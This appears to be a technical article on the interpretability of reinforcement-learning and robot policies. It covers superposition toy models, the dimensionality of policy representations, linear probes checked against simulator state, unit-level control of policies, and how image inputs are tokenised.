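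How much reward simple policies lost depended on the task. On HalfCheetah, some fairly simple policies passed 3,000, the score Kohler and colleagues counted as solving it. None solved Seaquest, an Atari game the researchers described with 180 state variables. A network gave the best balance of reward and simplicity for landing a spacecraft, and a tree did so for Pong.

Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues (2024), in *SMoSE*, designed a policy that combines eight linear controllers, called experts. At each step, a router scores every expert with a weighted sum of the state variables, and the expert with the highest score sets the action. Like a ReLU policy, SMoSE is a patchwork of linear formulas, but it has only eight. The paper compares the policy's average reward with that of SAC networks of three sizes. The smallest has about as many parameters as SMoSE uses for a single decision, and the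 table shows the other two.

| Task | SMoSE | SAC network with about as many parameters | Large SAC network (about 70,000 to 77,000 parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 7,310 | 8,992 | 11,810 |
| Walker2d | 4,224 | 4,021 | 4,358 |
| Hopper | 2,816 | 3,224 | 2,636 |
| Ant | 3,245 | 4,894 | 5,255 |
| Swimmer | 45 | 72 | 69 |

On HalfCheetah, SMoSE earned 38% less reward than the large network, and a SAC network with about as many parameters as SMoSE earned 24% less. More than half of the drop therefore appears to come from having fewer parameters, and the rest from the readable design. On Ant, most of the drop came from the design. The readable design reduced reward very little on Walker2d, where SMoSE came within 3% of the large network.

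Vincze and colleagues also interpreted the experts for Reacher, a task in which a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target. For one expert, the torques are approximately

τ₁ = 3.6x − 2.2Δx
τ₂ = 4.4Δy

where x is the target's horizontal position, and Δx and Δy are the fingertip's position minus the target's along each axis. By their reading, the first torque brings the fingertip toward the target and the second pushes it away vertically. Several other experts also push away from the target, and the researchers suggest that one of them builds momentum for the others to use. The formula alone can't confirm that. Someone would have to disable the expert and watch the arm, as with a unit in an ordinary network, though here there are only eight experts to test.

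## Does a simple task state mean that features overlap less?

A language model has to represent tens of thousands of words, and many more people, places and topics, in a few thousand dimensions. The HalfCheetah policy has 17 inputs and 256 units in each hidden layer. Superposition therefore seems likely to be severe in the language model and mild or absent in the policy. If so, researchers could separate the policy's features with simpler tools than sparse autoencoders. Nanda, however, guesses that smaller networks may have more superposition. Both arguments leave out how many features the policy computes from its inputs and how often those features are active at the same time.

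### When a network gains from sharing a dimension

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied about the simplest network that can show the effect. Its input x is a list of n feature values. A matrix W compresses them into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and the transpose of the same matrix tries to recover the originals:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column W_i of the matrix is the direction that stands for feature i. The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the dot product of two such directions, and it gives the amount of feature j that leaks into the output for feature i. The ReLU removes negative leaks, and a negative bias b can remove small positive ones too. Training minimises

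L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

where I_i is the importance of feature i. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

Without the ReLU, representing more features than the network has dimensions never helps, so the network keeps only the m most important features. With the ReLU, the best arrangement depends on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to fit five features into two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles. At 80% sparsity it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

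The arithmetic is short enough to do by hand for two equally important features in one dimension. Suppose each is present with probability p, independently of the other, and is then uniform between 0 and 1. The features can share the dimension by pointing in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1] and zero bias. The network stores h = x₁ − x₂ and outputs ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second. When only one feature is present, both outputs are exactly right. When both are present, the smaller value cancels part of the larger one. For example, values of 0.8 and 0.3 give outputs of 0.5 and 0, so each output is off by 0.3. The squared error is twice the square of the smaller value, and that square averages 1/6. Both features are present with probability p², so the expected loss from sharing is

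p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3

Alternatively, the network can give the whole dimension to one feature and always guess the average value of the other, p/2. The loss is then the variance of the neglected feature:

p/3 − p²/4

Sharing is better when p is below 4/7, or about 0.57. At p = 0.05, the loss is 0.0008 with sharing and 0.0160 with only one feature kept, about 19 times as much. At p = 0.9, the loss is 0.270 with sharing and 0.098 with one feature kept, so sharing is almost three times worse. If the second feature has importance I, less than the first feature's importance of 1, the threshold falls to 4I/(2 + 5I), which is 0.16 for a feature a tenth as important.

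Overlap between features can also make a linear probe misleading. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, works through a version of the example in which each feature is either on or off. The best linear readout of h explains exactly half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A readout with a ReLU explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, which is about 95% at p = 0.05. A linear probe can therefore score poorly on a feature that the next layer of the network reads almost perfectly.

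### Joint angles, contacts and objects

A joint angle is present at every step, so p = 1. Making two features share a dimension would then produce four times the loss of dropping one of them (0.333 against 0.083). Joint angles and speeds also take negative values, which makes storing two features in opposite directions even less useful, because a negative value of one looks the same as a positive value of the other. On this reasoning, a policy that mostly tracks the robot's body would gain little from superposition.

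Some evidence that features overlap less in simple tasks comes from outside robotics. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) progressively reduced the number of dimensions in small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. The number of features per dimension rose to about one and stopped there. Further compression made the networks fail instead of making more features share dimensions. The researchers think this is probably because these tasks need most of their features on every input, as control of a body does.

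Other quantities in robotics are rare. A gripper slips only occasionally, and a household robot may need to recognise hundreds of objects but have only a few in view. Such features can share dimensions with little interference. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) assumes that they do in VLAs, and justifies using an SAE on the grounds that a policy represents far more quantities than a layer has coordinates. That is plausible for a model pretrained on images and text, but a HalfCheetah policy has no objects to recognise. Its rarest features probably represent events such as stumbles. A foot that is on the ground for half of each stride is close to the threshold, so the toy model does not clearly predict whether features for ordinary footfalls would share dimensions.

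The toy model also assumes that features vary independently, but body variables don't. In a steady gait, the hip and knee move together. If two always-present variables have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, a single direction can represent both and lose only 5% of their combined variance. The network then can't distinguish them when they diverge, for example after a push. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) tested superposition on realistic word data and concluded that the standard account, which assumes sparse and uncorrelated features, is incomplete. Being always present therefore makes features less likely to share directions but doesn't rule it out.

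### Few state variables can need many features

The HalfCheetah policy has 17 inputs, but this doesn't limit how many features it can compute from them. There are 153 products of two inputs alone, counting squares. The inputs also don't include whether a foot is touching the ground, so the policy may need to estimate this from the posture and speeds. Each of these functions could be a feature with its own direction.

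Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, constructed an extreme case. The state is one number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The first action doubles the number and drops the whole-number part, which shifts its binary digits one place to the left. The second does the same and adds a tiny amount, 2⁻ᴴ, where H is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. The agent earns a reward whenever the number is at least one half, that is, when its first binary digit is 1. The agent can only influence a digit far to the right of the first, so the best policy is to use the second action when digit H + 1 is 0 and the first action otherwise. This policy alternates between the two actions across 2ᴴ⁺¹ intervals of the state, so for H = 10 it divides a single state variable into 2,048 intervals.

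Dong and colleagues proved that a policy made of linear pieces needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H to get even 92% of the best possible reward. They built this task to be hard, although they also found complex solutions in a fair share of randomly generated tasks. On several of the locomotion benchmarks, by contrast, a single matrix can earn a good reward. The number of features depends on how complicated the required behaviour is, which is hard to predict from the length of the state vector.

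### How many dimensions policies use

A policy might also need fewer dimensions than its state has, because it visits only some of the possible states. *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris, 2025) proves that the states a policy can reach from a given state in a short time during training lie close to a surface of at most 2d + 1 dimensions, where d is the number of action dimensions. HalfCheetah has six torques and 17 state variables, so its limit is 13. The limit doesn't depend on the number of state variables, so the gap between the two is larger for bodies with many sensors and few motors.

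The proof covers very wide networks with one hidden layer, very low learning rates and an environment without randomness. Tiwari and colleagues then estimated the dimension from states that trained policies visited in four MuJoCo tasks, including HalfCheetah and Walker2D, and found it below the limit in all four.

However, such a surface can be curved, and a curved surface with few dimensions can support many features. A perfectly periodic gait traces a closed loop, which is one-dimensional. If θ is the position along the loop, then none of the functions sin θ, cos θ, sin 2θ, cos 2θ and so on is a weighted sum of the others. The policy could use many of them to time its torques. A low-dimensional set of states can also go together with a wide, sparse representation. Tiwari and colleagues improved learning on several high-dimensional tasks by replacing one layer with a layer 1,024 units wide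 that favours sparse activations.

Todorov and Sabatelli (2026), in *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces*, limited the representation directly. After the encoder, the first part of the network, they inserted a fixed random projection onto k perpendicular directions, so that everything the network passes on to its outputs has to fit into k numbers. They then trained agents with different values of k, using ten seeds for each setting:

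- On classic control tasks such as swinging up a two-jointed pendulum, k = 2 matched the unrestricted network and k = 1 did clearly worse or failed.
- On simplified Atari games, which have image inputs, between one and three dimensions were enough.
- On full Atari games and four MuJoCo tasks, reward recovered once k passed a threshold that varied by task but was small compared with the encoder's 512 or 256 units.
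- On a set of ten robot-arm tasks that one network had to learn together, k = 24 did slightly better than no bottleneck.

For Humanoid, the researchers held k at 8 and varied the width of the encoder's last layer, which made little difference. The required dimension therefore seems to depend more on the task than on the size of the network. But the experiment can't show how many features pass through the bottleneck. Eight numbers might carry eight features at right angles, or twenty that overlap, and in the toy model a tight bottleneck is what forces features to overlap. The layers before and after the bottleneck can also compute many more features.

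A third approach measures how many independent directions the policy's response has. Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Phase*, did this for policies that control Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. They computed the policy's Jacobian, which for a ReLU policy is the gain matrix G. They averaged it over many states and calculated its effective rank from its singular values σ_i:

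effective rank = exp(−Σ_i q_i log q_i), with q_i = σ_i / Σ_j σ_j

The measure equals k if k singular values are equal and the others are zero. With 12 actions, its maximum is 12. Plain feedforward networks averaged 9.85, and SimBa networks, which add normalisation and connections that skip layers, averaged 9.77.

The difference between the two designs appeared only when Tommaselli and colleagues analyzed the phases of the gait separately instead of averaging over them. In SimBa policies, the effective rank was 1.36 higher when at most one foot was on the ground than when three or four were. In plain networks, the difference was 0.11. The SimBa policies also moved the real robot's joints more smoothly, but the designs differ in several ways at once, so the experiment can't show that the rank caused the smoothness. A higher rank also doesn't always mean a better gait. When the researchers doubled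 the number of training passes over each batch of data, the effective rank of SimBa's hidden features rose by about 25%, but the gait did not improve.

Rank also can't show whether features are in superposition, as Bereska and colleagues point out. Five features arranged as a pentagon in a plane overlap and two features at right angles don't, yet both sets have rank two. A policy that uses few dimensions could therefore have features that overlap a great deal or not at all.

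### Mixed neurons without overlap

Even if a policy has no superposition, its neurons may still be hard to read. Take two features, f₁ and f₂, and two neurons. If each neuron carries one feature, both are easy to interpret. Now rotate the representation by 45 degrees:

neuron 1 = (f₁ − f₂)/√2

neuron 2 = (f₁ + f₂)/√2

Both neurons now respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the two feature directions are still perpendicular, and reversing the rotation recovers f₁ and f₂ exactly. In their survey, Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap between feature directions, not by what individual neurons respond to.

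Elhage and colleagues explain that a function such as ReLU, which acts on each neuron separately, makes features more likely to align with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. Without such a function, the features could be rotated in any way and the network would work equally well. In the HalfCheetah policy, each unit in the first hidden layer starts from a weighted sum of all 17 inputs, so units that respond to several joints at once are expected and are not evidence of superposition.

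Polysemanticity can increase while superposition decreases. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, tends to make a network spread each feature over several neurons as a backup. Earlier work found that this makes neurons more polysemantic. Bereska and colleagues found that dropout reduced their count of features by up to half, perhaps because the backup copies take up space.

Todorov and Sabatelli's results show that a low-dimensional representation may still be hard to interpret. With a two-dimensional bottleneck, they could plot everything the network passed to its outputs. The points lay along a thin band, with the agent's estimate of future reward changing smoothly from one end to the other. Yet they describe these structures as "largely uninterpretable", because neither axis matched a meaningful property of the task. No ReLU acts directly on the two coordinates, so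 there was little reason to expect the axes to be meaningful.

The distinction affects which tool a researcher should choose. If a policy's features are only rotated, a linear probe for each known variable can recover them, at least where a single direction represents each variable. An SAE is more useful when features outnumber dimensions and few are active at once. Its sparsity penalty makes features that are always active harder to recover.

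### When overlap changes what a policy learns

In reinforcement learning, the agent's own choices determine which features occur together. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han et al., 2026) shows that this can lock an agent into a worse policy. In the paper's example, the agent chooses between two branches, S and E, and has to represent three features in two dimensions. Two features are active at a time. On S, these are feature 3 and either 1 or 2. On E, they are feature 1 and either 2 or 3. The agent must reproduce the values of the active features, and its return is a base reward (0 on S, 0.5 on E) minus the squared error.

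An agent that always chooses S never encounters features 1 and 2 together, so its best representation lets them share a direction and gives feature 3 the other one. It then has no error on S, and its return is 0. If it tries E, features 1 and 2 interfere half the time, the average error is 1, and the return is −0.5, so the agent keeps choosing S. But an agent trained on E would let features 2 and 3 share a direction and would earn 0.5. With these rewards, whether gradual learning leads to S or E depends only on how often the agent chooses E at the start. An agent that initially chooses E less than about 38% of the time always ends up choosing S.

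The researchers then trained neural networks with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on the same three features. They restricted the representation to 2 or 64 dimensions and kept the number of parameters the same. With two dimensions, all 100 agents that started out preferring E still favoured E at the end, but only 4 of the 100 that started out preferring S switched to E. With 64 dimensions, every agent ended up favouring E. In a longer task with four stages, the average return was 0.61 with two dimensions and 1.67 with 64.

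Shi and colleagues also tried to reduce overlap in more ordinary control tasks. They continued training existing agents on two tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite: turning an object with a simulated finger and hopping on one leg. One agent used SAC and the other used TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned world model. In some runs they rebalanced the training data across the phases of the task, and in others they penalized overlap within the representation.

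| Change to training | TD-MPC2, finger | TD-MPC2, hopper | SAC, finger | SAC, hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 749 | 177 | 258 | 40 |
| Rebalanced data | 863 | 206 | 269 | 29 |
| Weak overlap penalty | 826 | 184 | 248 | 51 |
| Strong overlap penalty | 783 | 103 | 266 | 33 |

The weak penalty helped in three of the four cases, but some differences are small compared with the variation between repeated evaluations. Changing how much TD-MPC2 explores, which doesn't target overlap, raised its hopper score to 217, higher than either of the other methods did. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the gains on these tasks don't show that superposition was the cause.

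The clear results come from networks that have to fit three features into two dimensions, a much tighter limit than the 256 units of an ordinary running policy. They still suggest a risk in interpreting policies, because features that never occur together in normal episodes can share a direction without any visible effect. An explanation based on recordings of those episodes may then fail when a push or an unfamiliar object makes the features occur together.

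### No common measurement yet

Superposition is well documented in language models. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) examined the unembedding matrices of four families of language models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. These matrices have one row for each token, and far more rows than dimensions. The average squared overlap between rows was roughly 1/m for a model with m dimensions, about what many directions spread as evenly as possible would produce. The same test would be meaningless for a policy that outputs six torques, because it has only six output rows.

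Bereska and colleagues offer a measure that could work for both. They train an SAE on a layer and calculate each SAE feature's share p_i of the total activation. The effective number of features is then

F = exp(−Σ_i p_i log p_i)

and dividing F by the number of units in the layer gives the degree of superposition. If 512 features are equally active in a layer with 256 units, the result is 2. On toy models with known features, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true degree of superposition. For one early layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, the paper gives two counts of effective features, about 10,000 and 5,600, which correspond to about 20 and 11 per unit. For the sorting and reversing networks, the result was at most about 1.

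Nobody appears to have measured feature overlap in the same way in an ordinary control policy and a language model. The closest result is a by-product of *The Objective Decides* (2026), which trained an SAE with 64 features on a 16-unit network for a pendulum. The SAE used 58 of them. This is poor evidence of heavy superposition in a network for such a simple system, because the number of active SAE features is not a reliable count of what the network represents. An SAE of this kind needs two features for any quantity that can be positive or negative, and Bereska and colleagues found that with a weak sparsity penalty the count keeps growing as the SAE gets larger.

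For the same reason, their measure can only compare networks analysed with the same settings. A fair test would be to train SAEs with the same expansion and penalty on a running policy, a VLA and a language model, and on randomly initialised copies of each. The toy model predicts a value of about 1 or less for the running policy, unless the policy computes many rarely active features.

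## Does knowing the simulator's true state make explanations easier to check?

A physics simulator makes it much easier to check what information a policy contains. It tracks the position and speed of every body and calculates every contact force. To find out what a policy's features stand for, a researcher can compare their activations with these true values at each step, without labelling anything by hand. The researcher can also save a state, return to it later, and change one variable while the others stay the same. The simulator helps less with checking how the policy uses the information, because it doesn't record what the network computes.

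Resetting also takes care. If a policy has a memory, the researcher has to restore that memory as well as the simulated world. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports 299 re-runs of recorded episodes with the same houses and random seeds. In 259 of them, the simulator drew a different target object. Low-precision arithmetic also made even repeated runs differ, so the researchers took their labels from the re-runs themselves.

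### How to train and test a position probe

The body's posture is part of a state-based policy's input, so finding it in the first layer reveals nothing new. It is more informative to find something the network has to compute, such as a foot contact that no sensor measures or the position of an object seen only through a camera.

The vision-language part of MolmoBot, the VLA in that study, receives images and an instruction but no joint readings, so it has to infer the positions of the gripper and the target object from the images. In an ordinary episode the gripper ends up at the object, so a probe for the object's position could succeed by reading the gripper's. The researchers placed the arm in ten poses and the object in five positions in each of 945 simulated scenes, and recorded the activations for the combinations. Across these combinations, the horizontal position of either the gripper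 or the object explained at most 2% of the variance in the other's.

For each recorded state i, let h_i be the activation vector, averaged over a group of tokens, and p_i the true position (x, y, z). The probe is a matrix W with three rows and an offset b, and training minimises

Σ_i ‖p_i − (W h_i + b)‖² + λ‖W‖²

The λ term keeps the weights small, so that the probe is less likely to fit accidents in the data. The researchers then tested the probe in houses that it had not seen during training. Holding out whole houses or episodes matters because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and a random split would test the probe on near copies of its training data. The score is

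R² = 1 − Σ_i ‖p_i − p̂_i‖² / Σ_i ‖p_i − p̄‖²

where p̂_i is the probe's prediction and p̄ the average position. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. The MolmoBot probes reached 0.92 for the gripper and 0.75 for the target object. In the part of the model that does receive joint readings, the gripper's position could be read with an R² of 0.998, which shows how much easier the task is when the answer is nearly in the input.

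A probe can still score well by using a shortcut. Tables differ in height from scene to scene, so it can predict an object's height by recognising the scene. When the researchers subtracted each scene's average position, the score for the target fell from 0.75 to 0.57, while the score for the gripper stayed at 0.92.

Changing the simulated world can expose other shortcuts. A probe for contact between gripper and object was right 91.3% of the time, against 65% for always guessing the more common answer. But contact usually happens at a predictable point in an episode, so the probe might have been tracking time. The researchers therefore moved the object into the gripper early, or pulled it away during a grasp, in steps of one centimetre. The probe still detected contact well above chance. Another probe identified the phase of the task (reaching, grasping, transporting or placing) with an average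 accuracy of 92%. But when the researchers froze the arm during a reach, this probe's output shifted toward grasping, and the share of steps with a command to close the gripper rose by 43 percentage points. The policy apparently infers the phase partly from whether the arm is moving, which recordings of normal episodes would not have revealed.

The last step is to change the network. To shift the probe's reading by a chosen displacement Δp, a researcher can add

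δ = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹Δp

to the activation, which is the smallest change that has this effect on the reading. If the policy uses the object's position as the probe reads it, the arm should now reach for a place displaced by about Δp. A researcher can also delete the directions that the probe reads and see whether behaviour suffers, as *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) does with probes for a VLA's actions, alongside a cruder test that injects activations from one task into another. The MolmoBot study edited the wrist angle and the gripper command but not the positions, so its position results show only that the information is present.

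### What probes have read from robot policies

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, studied OpenVLA, a VLA with 7 billion parameters, on ten simulated tasks in which the robot puts a bowl on a plate. They wrote detectors that used the simulator's state to label each of 236 statements as true or false, such as "the bowl is on the plate" or "the gripper is holding the bowl". They then trained two linear probes on each of 33 layers, one for the 224 statements about objects and one for the 12 about actions. Accuracy was above 90% at most layers, but much lower at the initial embedding layer.

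The high accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. Apart from two bowls, the objects started in the same places in every task, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this made the probes' job much easier. They had expected to find object information in earlier layers than action information, and the fixed starting places may also explain why they didn't. They removed only statements that were true less than 1% or more than 99% of the time, so a probe could still be 95% accurate on a statement that is true 5% of the time by always answering "false". They also recorded only successful episodes, five per task, so the results don't show whether the probes would work during a failure, when a monitor would be most useful.

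Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, tested whether the same model predicts how a scene will change. Their probes estimated e_{t+K} − e_t, the change in the model's own embedding of the scene from step t to K steps later. On held-out data, the best probes had an R² of 0.09 to 0.18 one step ahead and 0.52 to 0.67 thirty steps ahead, depending on the set of tasks. Predictions improve over longer intervals because a single step changes the scene so little that noise dominates.

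The thirty-step scores should be compared with a baseline, because the target itself contains e_t. If the present and future embeddings were unrelated but equally variable, the present one alone would explain half the variance of their difference. Molinari and colleagues therefore also trained probes on the embeddings alone, and probes that also received the model's internal activations did better in every comparison. They conclude that OpenVLA has an internal world model. A simpler explanation is that the activations contain information about what the robot is about to do, which is enough to predict the change when the robot behaves much as usual. The study didn't compare the predictions with the simulator's physical state or intervene on the activations. A stricter test would be to reset the simulator, force the robot to take an unusual action, and check whether the model can predict the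 result.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SleepWalking*, trained legged robots to climb stairs without cameras or any other view of the terrain. The policy has a recurrent memory and must infer the stairs from their effects on the robot's body. During training, an extra branch of the network also had to reconstruct the robot's motion and the surrounding terrain at the next step. The robot doesn't use this branch when it walks.

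Pan and colleagues trained linear probes on three layers of the humanoid's policy to predict both the true values from the simulator and the values that the extra branch had reconstructed. The table shows R² for the last layer before the action.

| Quantity | True value | Reconstructed value |
|---|---|---|
| Heights of the surrounding terrain | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Forward slope | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Speed of the body | 0.76 | 0.88 |
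| Joint speeds | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The true terrain is harder to read from the activations because the policy's estimate is often wrong. When the humanoid's foot first hit a step, the reconstructed slope was 0.175 radians and the true slope was about 0.3. Within half a second the estimate overshot to more than 0.5, then moved back toward the true value once the robot had a foot firmly on the step. The simulator's true state is therefore not always the right comparison. A researcher who compared the activations only with that state would conclude that this policy represents terrain poorly, even though it contains a clear but inaccurate estimate.

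The extra branch computes its reconstruction from one of the probed layers, so the reconstruction is bound to be readable there. It also stays readable through two further layers, which the reconstruction loss does not train directly, and this is more informative. But Pan and colleagues trained the network to hold this information, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary walking policy would hold it. They also didn't change the terrain estimate to see whether the robot steps differently.

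### Driving a robot through its own units

A method called Policy Dissection starts from single units and tests them by intervention. Li, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*, recorded every hidden unit of a trained policy together with movement attributes such as speed and turning rate. For each signal they computed a spectrogram S(d, ω), which gives the strength of each frequency ω in successive time windows d. They scored the mismatch between a unit z and an attribute s as

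D(z, s) = Σ_d Σ_ω [S_z(d, ω) − S_s(d, ω)]²

and assigned to each attribute the unit with the lowest average mismatch over five episodes.

The spectrogram ignores timing, so a unit that rises when speed falls can match as well as one that rises with it. To find the direction of the effect, Li and colleagues measured the average phase difference p between the two signals at their main frequency and calculated

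ρ = 1 − 2|p|/π

This is 1 when the signals rise and fall together, −1 when they move in opposite directions and 0 when they are a quarter of a cycle apart. They then held the unit at cρ while the policy ran, usually choosing the strength c by trial and error.

In a driving simulator, a policy reached its destination in 75% of unfamiliar test episodes on its own, with an average of 3.4 collisions per episode. When people could activate the matched units by pressing keys, it succeeded in 95%, with 0.05 collisions. People who took over the steering and throttle did about as well (92%), but they intervened for about 31 steps per episode, compared with fewer than three for people using the units. People also used the units to steer a four-legged robot around obstacles it could not sense. The robot covered an average distance of 16.9, compared with 6.6 without help and 18.6 for a policy with vision.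 A two-legged robot trained only to move forward could be made to crouch, jump and do a backflip.

In these tests, a person saw the obstacles and decided when to act, so the scores partly measure human skill. Another test avoided this problem by using an automatic controller to adjust the turning unit of a four-legged robot. The robot followed a target heading about as precisely as when it received turning commands through its normal input.

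The interventions are much stronger evidence than the frequency matching, because many parts of the body move at the same rhythm in a regular gait, so many units could match one attribute. But even a reliable control unit may not explain ordinary behaviour, since forcing it to a fixed value can produce movements the policy never makes on its own. Li and colleagues tested the method only on state-based policies.

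### Readable but unused

A policy can encode a quantity without acting on it. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave four robot policies scenes familiar from training but asked for a different object, which was also visible and within reach. In simulation, the policies went for the original object in 86.5–98.3% of trials and for the requested one in 0.5–13.0%. Yet in the two policies the researchers probed, linear probes identified the requested object almost perfectly.

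Jiang and colleagues read the object's identity from activations at the instruction tokens, which included the object's name, so high accuracy is unsurprising. The experiment still shows that a probe can be a misleading guide to behaviour, since its output was the correct target while the robot picked up the wrong object.

Probe accuracy is sometimes associated with task success. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026), a study of world action models, found that robots succeeded more often on instructions whose target a linear probe could identify more accurately. The paper notes that this association doesn't show that the robots succeeded more often because the target was easier to decode.

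Probes also find only what a researcher thought to look for. Lu and colleagues could test 236 statements because they had written a detector for each kind, but a policy may rely on something that none of those statements describes. A simulator makes it easy to add more physical quantities, but it doesn't provide labels for the network's own estimates, plans or habits. Researchers can look for these without labels, as Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) did in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, but then they have to work out what each feature means.

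### One step and a whole episode

An edit's effect on the next action when the observation is held fixed can differ greatly from its effect in a closed-loop rollout, where the policy responds to the consequences of its actions.

The MolmoBot researchers edited the model's representation of its wrist angle. A single edit changed the commanded wrist rotation by 0.33 degrees in the opposite direction for each degree written in. The policy behaved as if the wrist had already turned too far and needed to turn back. When they repeated the edit at every decision, the wrist's final angle shifted by 1.0 to 1.3 times the written angle, again in the opposite direction. They call this a belief edit because it changes the policy's estimate of its own state. By contrast, editing the representation of the gripper command opened or closed the gripper directly.

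A simple model shows why the two measurements differ. Let d_t be the difference between the edited and unedited runs after t decisions, and suppose that

d_{t+1} = a d_t + e_t

where e_t is the immediate effect of an edit and a is the share of an existing difference that remains after one decision. If the policy corrects 33% of any error it detects, a is 0.67, and writing in an extra 20 degrees has an immediate effect of −6.6 degrees. If the body is unstable, like a robot that is tipping over, a can be greater than 1. The last column of the table assumes a = 1.1 and an initial effect of only 0.1 degrees.

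| Decisions | One edit, corrected | Edit held, corrected | One edit, unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.6° | −6.6° | 0.10° |
| 2 | −4.4° | −11.0° | 0.11° |
| 5 | −1.3° | −17.3° | 0.15° |
| 10 | −0.2° | −19.6° | 0.24° |
| 50 | 0.0° | −20.0° | 10.7° |

The single 20-degree edit changes the next action 66 times as much as the edit in the unstable case does, but after 50 decisions only the edit in the unstable case still has an effect. Measuring only the next action would therefore be misleading. Measuring only the final state would be just as misleading, because the effect of the 20-degree edit has been corrected by then. Researchers need to report the immediate change in the action and the outcome of the episode separately. With a simulator, they can measure both by running the episode from the same starting state with and without the edit.

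### Where the true state is missing

Much of this advantage disappears with real robots. When the MolmoBot researchers studied recordings of real robots, they no longer had the true positions of objects and could not intervene partway through an episode. They could study only four of their seven variables, and instead of distance to the target, they had to use distance to where the gripper eventually grasped.

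For most of what language models do, no such record exists. A researcher can label the grammatical number of a noun or the city named in a prompt, but no program holds the full state of the situation a passage describes. Constructed tasks are the exception. Molinari and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes recovered the state of the board from the activations of a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. A short program can calculate the true board after every move, so these labels are as exact as a simulator's. Researchers still disagree about what the model learned. According to *Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models*, interpretability tests suggest that models trained on tasks like Othello have robust world models, while behavioural tests cast doubt on this.

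## What takes the place of a word when the input is pixels and joint angles?

Word-like tokens help researchers analyse a language model in three ways. They mark where information enters, so researchers know which position to trace forward from. Researchers can also replace one token with another, such as "keys" with "key", and get another sentence that somebody could have written. Finally, people already share an understanding of what words mean, so they can name a feature by reading the words that activate it. Camera images and joint angles have no unit that is obviously useful in all three ways. The main candidates are the pixel, the image patch, the single sensor reading and the event in time.

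### Pixels

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. To find out which of them matter, researchers often draw an attribution map, also called a saliency map, which scores each pixel by its effect on the output. In the simplest version, the score is the slope of the output y with respect to the pixel's value x_i:

score_i = |∂y/∂x_i|

If a saliency map is bright around the ball in Breakout, small changes to those pixels would alter the network's output. But the ball's position, direction or colour could each produce the same bright spot, so the map doesn't show which of them the network has recognised.

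Pixels are also hard to swap. Changing one pixel only adds a speck of noise, so to move the ball, a researcher has to erase it in one place and draw it in another. If the policy receives several recent frames, the edits have to agree across all of them. Otherwise the test uses an input that the game could never produce.

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed how researchers had used saliency maps to explain reinforcement learning agents, and found these explanations often subjective and impossible to falsify. The paper then tested hypotheses drawn from three types of map by making counterfactual changes to Atari games, and concluded that the maps are better for exploring an agent's behaviour than for explaining it.

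### Image patches

A vision transformer cuts an image into a grid of squares, called patches, and turns each one into a token. In π0.5, a widely used VLA, a 224-by-224 image becomes 256 tokens, so each patch is 14 pixels wide. Researchers can then directly apply tools built for transformers, such as following attention between patches or replacing the activations of one patch. But patches don't correspond to objects. A mug may cover a dozen patches, one of them may also contain part of the gripper, and the mug falls on different patches when the camera moves.

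Patches can still acquire word-like meanings inside a model. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) applies the logit lens to patches within labelled objects in vision-language models. For a plate, the readouts were uninformative in the early layers and became "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onward. For a hat and a bowl, the right word ranked first from almost the first layer. These models produce text, so the result doesn't show that the same readout works after a model has learned to produce actions.

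A bigger problem is that the information at a patch may have nothing to do with that part of the image. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports this in DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. About 2% of its output tokens had vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. These outliers mostly appeared in uniform background areas, where a patch looks much like its neighbours. A linear probe identified the position of an outlier patch 22.8% of the time, compared with 41.7% for an ordinary patch. But a probe that read a single outlier token identified the type of aircraft in a photograph 79.1% of the time, compared with 17.1% for an ordinary token. The model had apparently discarded the local content of some background patches and used their tokens to store information about the whole image.

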